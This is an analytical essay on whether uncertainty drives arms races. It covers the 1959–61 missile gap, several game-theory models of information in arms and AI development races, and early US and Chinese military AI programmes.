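A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959, but when it met in August it learned of only 15. It concluded that the Soviet missile programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. US intelligence agencies accepted this, but in February 1960 they still forecast 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961.

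Thomas Gates, who had replaced McElroy, told Congress that January that there was no gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators were suspicious, and Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a hearing a week later, wanted to know why the administration had changed its standard. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, replied that the agency had new evidence as well as a new method. Gates's principle was sensible, but the analysts knew hardly more about Soviet intentions than about Soviet capabilities.

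The Air Force disagreed with the other agencies mainly about Soviet intentions. Its intelligence chief, James Walsh, agreed that there was no crash programme, but he thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority, and he forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963. Fear of a surprise attack on the bases of Strategic Air Command, which operated the American nuclear bombers, lay behind all the forecasts and made this a stag hunt with a ruinous penalty for being caught unprepared. In the State Department's text of the February 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts calculated that 400 to 500 missiles ready to fire in mid-1961 would give the Soviets a very high assurance of severely damaging those bases.

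Nobody could find a Soviet force close to that size. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts worked out that a programme of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. But spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the Air Force could always reply that the missiles were somewhere else. As Bird and Bird point out, the analysts had to prove that the missiles did not exist, which required pictures of every place where a launcher might be.

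President Eisenhower stopped U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests and partly in the hope of an arms control agreement. After they resumed, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960 whose targets included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where it would have found launch facilities, and the flights ended. In August the agencies produced an estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, with 36 dissenting footnotes and three rival forecasts for mid-1963. According to the State Department's text, the Army and Navy favoured 200 launchers, Dulles 400 and the Air Force 700. The Army complained in one footnote that its colleagues were overestimating because they dismissed the failure to find missiles as insufficient evidence.

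### Who gained from high numbers

The Air Force, which operated the bombers and ICBMs that would answer a Soviet build-up, gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The low forecasts were closest to the truth, but their accuracy doesn't show that the Army and Navy were disinterested. Bird and Bird say that the services' positions reflected their belief that the forecasts would affect their share of the defence budget.

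Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in January 1961, always maintained that the Air Force had acted in good faith. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said that someone leaked the Air Force's estimate to Stuart Symington, a senator and former Air Force secretary, who passed it to John F. Kennedy. Kennedy believed it and used it against Eisenhower's administration in the 1960 campaign.

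Khrushchev was the only person who had to lie for the belief in a missile gap to spread. American officers and candidates could quote his boasts, and Soviet secrecy made those boasts hard to disprove. The Soviet government created part of the uncertainty, and people in Washington who had nothing to gain from a low estimate of Soviet missiles helped to prolong it.

### What the satellites found

In August 1960 a satellite from the secret Corona programme returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them the missile gap was a hoax. Photographs from June and July 1961 showed two ICBM complexes and none in many other suspected areas.

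On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The table shows how many launchers they expected at each stage. Its bottom row gives the numbers analysts settled on after studying the whole programme later in the 1960s.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 | Air Force figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 | 640 |
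| August 1960 | about 50–200, depending on the agency | – | 200–700, depending on the agency | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 | about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **38** | **91** | **91** |

The new figure for 1961 was still too high, but the forecast for 1963 was very accurate. The State Department's text of the September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also gives 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe, so the threat to America's allies was real.

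McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, had decided much earlier that the gap was in America's favour. Gilpatric told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that they had reached this conclusion by February or March. McNamara told reporters, which embarrassed the White House, and by his account Republicans asked for the election to be rerun.

On 21 October Gilpatric made the point deliberately, in a speech to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia. He said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value, in a passage quoted in *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* (Real Time 1960s). He added that any attack that brought American nuclear forces into play would be an act of self-destruction. Time magazine, which printed extracts as *Our Real Strength*, reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text.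 In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he said that one of the speech's two purposes concerned the Soviet Union and access to Berlin. The speech gave a clearer picture of American strength, but Gilpatric was using it to warn Moscow rather than to reassure it.

### A thousand Minutemen anyway

Doubt about Soviet missiles was not the United States' only reason to build its own, because it kept building after a new estimate settled that doubt in September 1961. Two days after the estimate, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 900 Minuteman ICBMs in protected silos and 100 mobile ones by 1967, along with 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. In September 1967, McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech listed 1,000 Minuteman launchers, all underground, and 656 for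 Polaris. The totals matched those he had recommended six years earlier, while the Soviet ICBM force had grown from four launchers to several hundred.

Some of this was momentum, since the government had already ordered 600 Minutemen by November 1961. The Air Force wanted 600 more in the next budget, but McNamara proposed 100. Better intelligence helped him resist, because he could argue that the United States would notice a larger Soviet build-up in time to expand its own production. He planned for annual spending on strategic forces to fall from $9.3 billion in the 1962 budget to $4.1 billion in 1967.

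But photographs of launch sites could not show what the Soviets would build next. In September the analysts had declined to forecast beyond mid-1963. McNamara used a likely range of 200 to 400 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1964, and a worst case of about 850. Both match the forecasts the agencies and the Air Force had made in June, before the revision.

Domestic politics mattered too. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, a White House budget paper, records that most of the advisers who reviewed McNamara's plan thought it was larger than they could justify on military grounds alone, especially given the new intelligence. They also worried that even this force might look small to a public that expected ever more missiles, and suggested that the government could stress the slowing pace of American production when presenting the budget. They asked whether the plan would provoke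 a Soviet build-up, but admitted that this was hard to analyse. The paper is good evidence that they considered public opinion, but it doesn't show that public opinion produced the figure of 1,000.

Much of the planned force had little to do with the missile gap. McNamara wanted to be able to hit bomber bases, air defences and other military targets even after a Soviet attack. He thought a smaller force, able only to destroy cities, would do less to deter attacks on America's allies. His shortest target list for 1965 had 1,200 entries, of which only 300 were Soviet ICBM sites. Perfect knowledge of Soviet ICBMs would not have settled the dispute over Berlin or removed the Soviet missiles pointed at Europe.

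McNamara was still planning for the worst in December 1962, when he told Kennedy that the estimates of what the country needed contained many uncertainties and advised him to "take that requirement and double it and buy it". The transcript appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014).

### The Soviet build-up

The Soviet Union had 340 operational ICBM launchers in October 1966 and 720 a year later. By October 1972 it had 1,527, according to a declassified American estimate published by The Black Vault. In 1967 McNamara blamed an "action-reaction phenomenon" for fuelling the arms race, and the order of events fits his explanation. The Americans had built a large lead and announced it, and Khrushchev's successors could no longer rely on claims about missiles they did not have. But if the Soviet buildup was a reaction, it was a reaction to a lead the Soviets knew about, so it did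 not require uncertainty about American capabilities.

The timing also suggests that the build-up was not entirely a reaction. American analysts thought that the Soviets had begun urgent work on a second generation of ICBMs in about 1958 and wanted several hundred launchers. The Soviets were therefore probably already working towards the first few hundred before Gilpatric spoke. The rapid growth after 1966 is harder to explain from American estimates, which record when launchers appeared but give little evidence of why Soviet leaders ordered them.

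In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued against the idea that exaggerated fears drove the competition. He checked 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that American defence secretaries made from 1962 to 1971. The middle of the predicted range was too high in only two. He also argued that an inflated threat can discourage a response by making it look futile, as when McNamara rejected a large missile defence system. Wohlstetter's count undermines any general rule that governments assume the worst about their rivals. But it starts after the missile gap, which he accepted was an overestimate, so fear could still have played a role in those years.

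The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, goes further and denies that the United States was ever the main cause of an action-reaction race. It objects that the action-reaction theory treats other governments as unable to decide for themselves what their security requires. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, thought that the Soviets built up whether or not the Americans did. The record of the 1960s partly supports his view, since the Soviet force grew fastest after the United States had settled on the size of its own.

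The argument that uncertainty drove the build-up is strongest for the American decisions of 1957 to 1961. Corona's first film arrived almost three years after Sputnik, when many of the new programmes were well under way. If Washington had seen the same photographs in 1958, it would have had much less reason to rush a dozen programmes at once, though it would still have wanted missiles for the other 900 targets.

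## Formal models of doubt, information and racing

Economists and political scientists have used mathematical models to study whether better information calms rivals in general, which the missile gap alone cannot settle. They disagree, largely because their models cover different doubts. A government may be unsure whether its rival wants to arm, how capable the rival is, whether the technology will work, or how much it would gain by winning.

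### One per cent is enough

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, took the stag hunt and asked what happens when neither government knows how much the other dislikes arming. Two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that builds pays a cost *c*, which includes political and moral costs as well as money, and only that state knows how high its *c* is. If it builds alone, it also gains *µ* for being ahead. If it alone does not build, it loses *d*. A state that expects its rival to build with probability *p* therefore does best to build when

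*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*µ* + *pd*

Suppose that a state's cost of building a weapon is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10, that a state loses 12 if only its rival arms, and that it gains 0.1 if it alone arms. The 1 per cent of states with a cost below 0.1 build regardless of what their rivals do, because being ahead is worth more to them than the weapon costs. The rest would rather that nobody built, so in 98 per cent of pairings both governments prefer mutual restraint.

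But each government has to allow for the 1 per cent. With *p* at 0.01, the right-hand side of the rule is 0.099 + 0.12, or about 0.22. A state with a cost of 0.2 would have preferred not to build the weapon, but it now builds as a precaution. Its rival can work this out and raises its estimate of *p* to 2.2 per cent, which lifts the cut-off to 0.36.

| Step in the reasoning | Chance that the rival arms | Cost below which a state arms |
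|---|---|---|
| Start | any | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 25% | 3.04 |
| 15 | 66% | 7.99 |
| 17 | 96% | 11.53 |

At step 17 the cut-off passes 10, the highest cost any state can have, so every state arms. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of plans in which neither side would gain by changing its own plan alone. A state with a cost of 5 would arm only if it saw at least a 41 per cent chance of its rival arming, yet it arms even though only 1 per cent of states are truly aggressive.

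Jervis suspected that spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them, but in this model leaders arm because they understand the spiral perfectly. Real officials are unlikely to work through all 17 steps of the reasoning, and if both governments stopped after five, fewer than one state in ten would arm. A race is certain only if governments follow the reasoning to its end or reach the same conclusion more quickly, for example by habitually assuming the worst.

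The chain also needs enough low-cost states to continue. Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that, for every cost *c*, the share of states with costs below *c*, multiplied by *d*, must be at least *c*. The example meets this condition easily. It would not if low costs were rarer, with the chance of a cost below *c* being (*c*/10)² instead of *c*/10. If the gain from arming alone is also raised to 1, so that 1 per cent of states still arm regardless, the cut-off starts at 1, rises to 1.11 and settles at about 1.14, and only 1.3 per cent of states need to arm.

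This model addresses a gap in Meserole's essay, which took the distrust between Washington and Beijing as given. Very little distrust may be enough to start an arms race, provided that each side is also unsure how many ordinary, fairly cautious governments would arm if they were nervous. But the doubt is about the rival's willingness to arm, so knowing exactly what the rival's weapons can do would not remove it.

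### Hawks, doves and cheap talk

Baliga and Sjöström show that talking before deciding whether to arm can help governments avoid an arms race, even though promises are easy to make and no court enforces them. This is surprising because every state wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself. Every state therefore has reason to send the same reassuring message, which gives its rival little reason to believe it.

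In the example, states fall into three groups, divided at costs of about 1.53 and 2.05. The 80 per cent with costs above 2.05 truthfully call themselves doves. The 15 per cent with costs below 1.53 also call themselves doves but arm anyway. The 5 per cent in between openly call themselves hawks.

When two hawks meet, neither arms, because each has shown that it is not one of the states that arm regardless. When a hawk meets a dove, both arm. A state in the middle accepts this because it wants above all to do the same as its rival. It gives up the chance to lull the rival, but it learns what the rival will do. Its frankness also helps the sincere doves, because the states most likely to panic next are no longer in the dovish group, so precautionary arming stops spreading.

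With these numbers, both states always arm if they cannot talk. If they can talk, neither arms in about 63 per cent of cases, one arms alone in 24 per cent and both arm in 12 per cent. The share of cases in which neither arms rises to about 85 per cent if the gain from arming alone falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which makes truly aggressive states ten times rarer.

In that 24 per cent of cases, talking leaves a sincere dove as the only unarmed side, because it trusted an insincere one. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British one and which Hitler did not intend to respect. They think both sides may have been sincere about the 1963 test ban treaty.

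Knowing just one side's cost can also stop the spread. If everyone knew the second state's cost in the example, there would be an equilibrium in which it held back whenever that cost was above 0.22, which is 98 per cent of the time. The first state would then have nothing to fear, and would hold back too unless it belonged to the aggressive 1 per cent. So one government could calm both by showing its own reluctance, even if it learned nothing about the other. But reluctance is hard to show, because an aggressive government would also like to look reluctant.

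Baliga and Sjöström point out that none of this helps in a prisoner's dilemma. They also admit that they assume mutual distrust is the problem, so their model cannot show whether a real rivalry fits the spiral model or the deterrence model.

### When knowing a rival's strength adds danger

Doubt about capabilities can have the opposite effect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 0 under full enmity and at 0.5 when enmity is one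 half.

Suppose two teams have full enmity and abilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any ability, even its own, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning and its chance of causing a disaster by half a point each. These effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and there is no risk.

If each team learns only its own ability, weak teams cut safety to improve their chances. A team with ability 0.4 keeps safety of only 0.2, because it will probably lose otherwise. If both teams are weak, the winner will have taken little care over safety. If each team also learns the other's ability, the danger comes from close contests. The leader keeps safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, so with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

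| Chance of disaster with two teams | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full enmity, abilities from 0 to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity of one half, abilities from 0 to 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Learning the rival's ability therefore raises the danger in the first row and lowers it in the second. Armstrong and colleagues still concluded that a race is safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own, and they called the danger from such knowledge an information hazard.

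The earlier model assumed that the team with the better score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states instead of teams and adds luck. Luck matters less as a number *m*, called decisiveness, rises. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when *m* is 6 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20.

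The result changes when luck helps decide the winner. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners if they find they are close. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge as long as *m* is below 6. Above that, public knowledge is more dangerous, because states that know they are close also know that a small sacrifice of safety is very likely to decide the race. The danger grows if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. With high enmity, and both states contributing equally to overall safety, each may keep only 55 per cent of the safety it would otherwise have kept, because it no longer gets the full benefit of its own care.

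Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the American missile build-up as a case of private information. They argue that Khrushchev hoped the Americans would see themselves as hopelessly behind and give up, but he offered boasts instead of proof, so the Americans took risks to catch up. This explanation fits the years before 1961 fairly well but the later years badly. A large, known gap ought to have slowed the race, but both sides went on building after 1961. The model is about being first with a new technology, and it may not cover how much of that technology each side decides to buy once both have it.

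Both models also assume that a race is already under way, and cover only how much safety the competitors will give up. So they don't show that ignorance would have kept anyone from racing. A government could join a race because it is unsure how good its rival is, as Meserole feared, and then become more reckless when it finds out that the rival is close. Whether the estimated eight-month gap between leading American and Chinese AI models counts as close depends on how much such a lead affects the outcome of the race, and nobody has a good measure of that.

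### Doubt about whether racing pays

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that could agree to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Pausing creates no risk. Racing makes a state more likely to develop superintelligence first, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the technology, with terrible results for both states. They ask how bad that catastrophe must be before a selfish government would pause.

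The answer depends on a quantity they call technological uncertainty. Suppose the two are equally capable and the winner takes everything. At an uncertainty of 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time. At 0.2 it wins 68 per cent of the time. With less to gain from racing, governments need less fear to hold them back:

| Technological uncertainty | Catastrophe cost above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Catastrophe cost above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
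|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.2 |

The costs are multiples of the value of a safe win. When the cost lies between the two figures in a row, the states face a stag hunt, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to. Above the second figure, each pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty lowers both figures, so a mutual pause is stable over a wider range of costs. Shrinking the winner's advantage by 30 per cent also helps, lowering the 1.59 in the first row to 0.81.

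Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Their equations don't quite support that reading, because in them one of the two states always wins. If there were a 50 per cent chance that nobody could build superintelligence, the expected gains and losses from racing would both halve, and the better choice would stay the same unless racing were expensive in itself. The uncertainty in the equations is about whether extra speed wins. It is the reciprocal of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness, so an uncertainty of 0.1 is an *m* of 10. In both models, governments are more careful when cutting corners may not help them win.

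Roussel and colleagues also suspect that doubt about which side is ahead would make a pause easier, but they left this for later work. They concede that the conditions for a pause currently look limited. Two of the seven researchers are at the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely.

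The American atomic bomb programme involved both kinds of doubt, about the technology and about the rival's progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission in open journals. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. Spending then rose sharply, reaching 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP by 1944. Doubt about the physics seems to have held the Americans back at first, though their entry into the war in December 1941 could explain much of the change. Uncertainty about Germany's progress pushed them to continue. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

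### Seeing a rival stop

In all these models, each side makes a single, irreversible choice. If rivals can watch each other and respond, visibility also lets one side hold back on condition that the other does.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the proportional gain in profits from going slightly further no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. If news of a stop travels very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped first would lose ground long before its rival noticed.

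Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and better monitoring can make things worse. A firm that will hear quickly that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for that news before stopping itself, so both may wait. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

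Fudenberg and Koh returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half the speed of a race. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever if racing would carry a constant disaster risk of more than 5 per cent a year. Racing can still be an equilibrium above that level, because neither firm wants to slow down alone.

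If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, the firm can build a large lead before its rival can react. The longer the progress stays hidden, the more tempting this is. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's ability could be a hazard, but Fudenberg and Koh find that not knowing it can also be one, because the firms in their model can respond to what they see.

Both models are about profit-maximising firms, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the models may also apply to the United States and China. A state would probably find it harder than a firm to show that it had stopped, since it can keep military projects secret for years.

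### Learning what winning is worth

A government can also be unsure of its own interests. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) model a crisis in which two parties each choose how far to escalate before giving way. As they escalate, a disaster that neither controls becomes more likely. If it happens before either party gives way, both get nothing. Otherwise, the party that gives way gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it.

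Suppose winning could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to each party. If neither party knows its own value, each acts as though it were 5, and the crisis ends peacefully 28.6 per cent of the time. If each privately learns its own value, the chance of peace rises to 53.3 per cent. Parties that learn they have a lot at stake hold out longer, while those that learn they have little give way early. The early retreats matter more because one party giving way is enough to end the crisis. On average, each party still plans to run as much risk as before, but the expected build-up of risk by the first planned retreat falls by a third.

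The result is not evidence that governments should reveal their weapons or plans, because neither party has to learn anything about the other. It also depends on the average value of winning staying the same. If both parties come to think that winning is worth more, peace becomes less likely. In Sorokin and Winter's example, the average value of winning rises from one half to two thirds and the chance of peace falls from 87 to 81 per cent. Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world was a claim about the value of winning, and in this model leaders who came to believe it would hold out longer.

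It can also help if only one party learns more about its interests. If the two start out alike, a small improvement in one side's understanding helps half as much as the same improvement in both. But if one already understands its interests better than the other, a further improvement on one side can make peace less likely. Sorokin and Winter model how a confrontation ends, and neither party builds anything, so the link to an arms race is indirect. A government that has thought carefully about what a lead in AI would bring may find that it would gain less than it had supposed, and may then be more willing to give way in a dispute about that lead.

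### Safety warnings and acceleration

Information about danger can also speed up a rival. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled an AI laboratory that finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. A public warning lets others protect themselves, but a competing laboratory may conclude from it that the sender is ahead and speed up its own research.

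Suppose that 60 per cent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced (*q* = 0.6). The rival gains from accelerating only if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is above 40 per cent (*u* = 0.4). If the rival accelerates, an advanced sender loses 3 (*K*<sub>H</sub> = 3), because it has a valuable lead to protect, and any other sender loses 1 (*K*<sub>L</sub> = 1). Preparing a warning lowers the sender's payoff by between 0 and 10 (*C* = 10).

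If every laboratory with evidence had to publish it, the rival would put the chance at 60 per cent and would always accelerate. When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories keep quiet more often than others do, so a warning is weaker evidence of progress. The rival then accelerates only some of the time. To find out how often, Ding first works out the reward for warning at which it would always accelerate:

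*K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>)/(*q* − *u*) = 3 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2)/0.2 = 4.6

For any smaller reward, the chance of acceleration is the reward divided by 4.6. The reward includes the sender's own benefit from reducing the danger as well as any outside payment. Raising it from 2.3 to 3.45 has these effects:

| Reward for warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning |
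|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 8% | 18% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3.45 | 12% | 27% | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The rival's belief about the sender stays at 0.4 because the two laboratories keep adjusting to each other. If it rose above 0.4, the rival would accelerate after every warning, which would deter advanced laboratories from sending warnings. They would start sending them again if the belief fell below 0.4, because the rival would then never accelerate. Someone who tracked only this belief would see no change, even though there are 50 percent more warnings and each is 50 percent more likely to set off an acceleration, so accelerations more than double.

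Warnings can still be worthwhile. In Ding's example, protective measures cut the risk of an accident by three percentage points, while acceleration adds four. Warnings therefore reduce risk on balance if the rival accelerates in response to fewer than three in four of them. The higher reward raises the response rate to exactly that threshold. Without outside payment, voluntary warnings always reduce risk, because a laboratory that shares in the danger will issue one only if the protection outweighs the harm from a faster rival.

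A confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem works better. Suppose a public warning brings a reward of 3.45 and a confidential report, which the rival never sees, brings 3.15. Many advanced laboratories then switch to the confidential channel. The chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning falls from 0.75 to 0.1, even though its belief about the sender is still 0.4. Reporting also rises, to about 32 per cent of advanced laboratories and 34 per cent of the others.

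Ding models firms, not states. The rival wants a share of a market that is still open, and its only information is the warning itself. A government would have spies and other sources, and it might care more about the danger than about catching up. The model also leaves out direct evidence of capability, such as test scores, which real announcements often contain and which would give a rival a much clearer reason to hurry.

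"Racing" means different things in the table below. In the first two rows it means building a weapon, and for Sorokin and Winter it means holding out in a crisis. In the rest it means pursuing a dangerous technology faster or less safely.

| Model | What is uncertain | What comes to light | Does racing rise or fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baliga and Sjöström | The rival's willingness to arm | Nothing | Rises, until every state arms |
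| Baliga and Sjöström | The rival's willingness to arm | Hawkish or dovish messages, or one side's true cost of arming | Falls |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team's ability | Each team's own ability | Rises |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The rival's ability | The rival's ability | Rises with full enmity, can fall with less |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The rival's capability | The rival's capability | Falls, unless small leads decide the race |
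| Roussel and colleagues | Whether extra speed wins | That it usually does | Rises |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival has stopped | A stop, sooner | Usually falls, can rise when trust is middling |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The rival's hidden progress | That progress, sooner | Falls |
| Sorokin and Winter | What winning is worth to each party | Each party's own figure, privately | Falls if both learn, can rise if only one does |
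| Ding | How advanced the sender is | Proof of a danger | Rises if the danger is a strong enough sign of progress |

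## American and Chinese military AI programmes since 2014

The American and Chinese armed forces have acted in turn, whereas rivals in most of these models choose at the same moment. For more than a decade, people on each side have justified their work on military AI by pointing to the other. Much of what they said is public, so readers can compare it with what they were already doing.

### The Third Offset

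On 15 November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the US secretary of defence, told his department to find new ways to keep American military superiority. He warned in a speech that "enduring and emerging powers" were challenging the world order America had helped to build (AIP, *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative*, 2014).

Officials called the effort the Third Offset Strategy. In two earlier "offsets", the United States had used better technology to make up for larger Soviet forces, first with nuclear weapons and later with stealth aircraft and guided weapons. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, led the third. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that American planners believed China and Russia had used the years the United States spent fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan to acquire long-range missiles and air defences, which would make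 it much harder for American forces to reach a war in Asia or Europe. The history does not consider how far American intelligence agencies shared this view.

In Brussels in April 2016, Deputy Secretary Work said that the United States was not planning for any war and that its Third Offset Strategy was "about preserving the peace, not fighting wars" (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*). He wanted "overmatching capabilities" that would convince any country that attacking was folly, and he expected AI and autonomous machines to provide them. He also expected rivals to copy whatever America did, since companies were developing most of the technology and selling it worldwide. He was "okay with that" as long as America stayed ahead.

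None of this sounds like deliberate escalation, but two countries cannot both have military superiority over each other. Work also wanted to be able to send forces "into any area at the time and place of our own choosing". The United States needs that ability to defend distant allies, but it would need the same ability to attack China. Britain's navy posed the same problem for Japan between the world wars.

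### What Chinese officers made of it

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), followed the Third Offset closely. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The earliest already called for China to have "some sense of urgency" about American decision-making software. Few others appeared before 2015, when interest began to grow quickly. Ninety of the 140 mention the United States, and they mention it more often than all other countries combined.

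In 2017 Wang Li, of the state-owned defence company CETC, wrote that the United States had released the Third Offset strategy to "widen the gap with potential opponents" and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Another article called AI the strategy's key supporting technology, but Gentile and colleagues found that some of the strategy's leaders, and at times Work himself, had no fixed view about which technologies would matter.

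Officers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) were impressed when AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese-language sources, describes high-level PLA seminars on the match and a commentary comparing the Go board to a battlefield. PLA writers feared a "generational gap" between their forces and America's, and even a "technological surprise attack".

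Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defence University, gave the clearest reason for alarm. He thought a country that mechanised late could catch up by buying equipment, and one that computerised late could catch up gradually. But with AI, he wrote, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not leave enough time. In the stag hunt, this means that a state receives a very low payoff if it is the only one unarmed.

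Hu's fear was about capabilities, and he had surprisingly little evidence for it. One of his examples was AlphaGo, which DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had built to play the board game Go. The other was Deep Green, a Pentagon project from the mid-2000s to help commanders predict how a battle might develop.

The articles are also a biased sample. Wang's employer makes military drones and stood to gain if China decided it was behind, much as the US Air Force stood to gain from a missile gap. People who write about military AI tend to believe in its value, though two of the few dissenters, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

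### The 2017 plan and "intelligentized" warfare

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called AI "a new focal point of international competition" and set a target for China's AI industry to reach 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. The military uses of AI it described included command decisions, war-gaming and equipment, but much of the plan concerned industry, research and education.

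The White House had published two AI policy documents in October 2016, and some analysts thought China had copied them. The study of 140 articles goes further, arguing that the Third Offset and AlphaGo made China insecure and compelled it to react. Kania's chronology suggests a smaller American influence. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from May 2015, already covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016. The head of the Chinese technology company Baidu had been campaigning for a national "China Brain" project since 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee. Kania takes a sensible middle position in a later essay for the Hoover Institution, writing that worries about Western AI catalysed the Chinese government's decision "to some extent".

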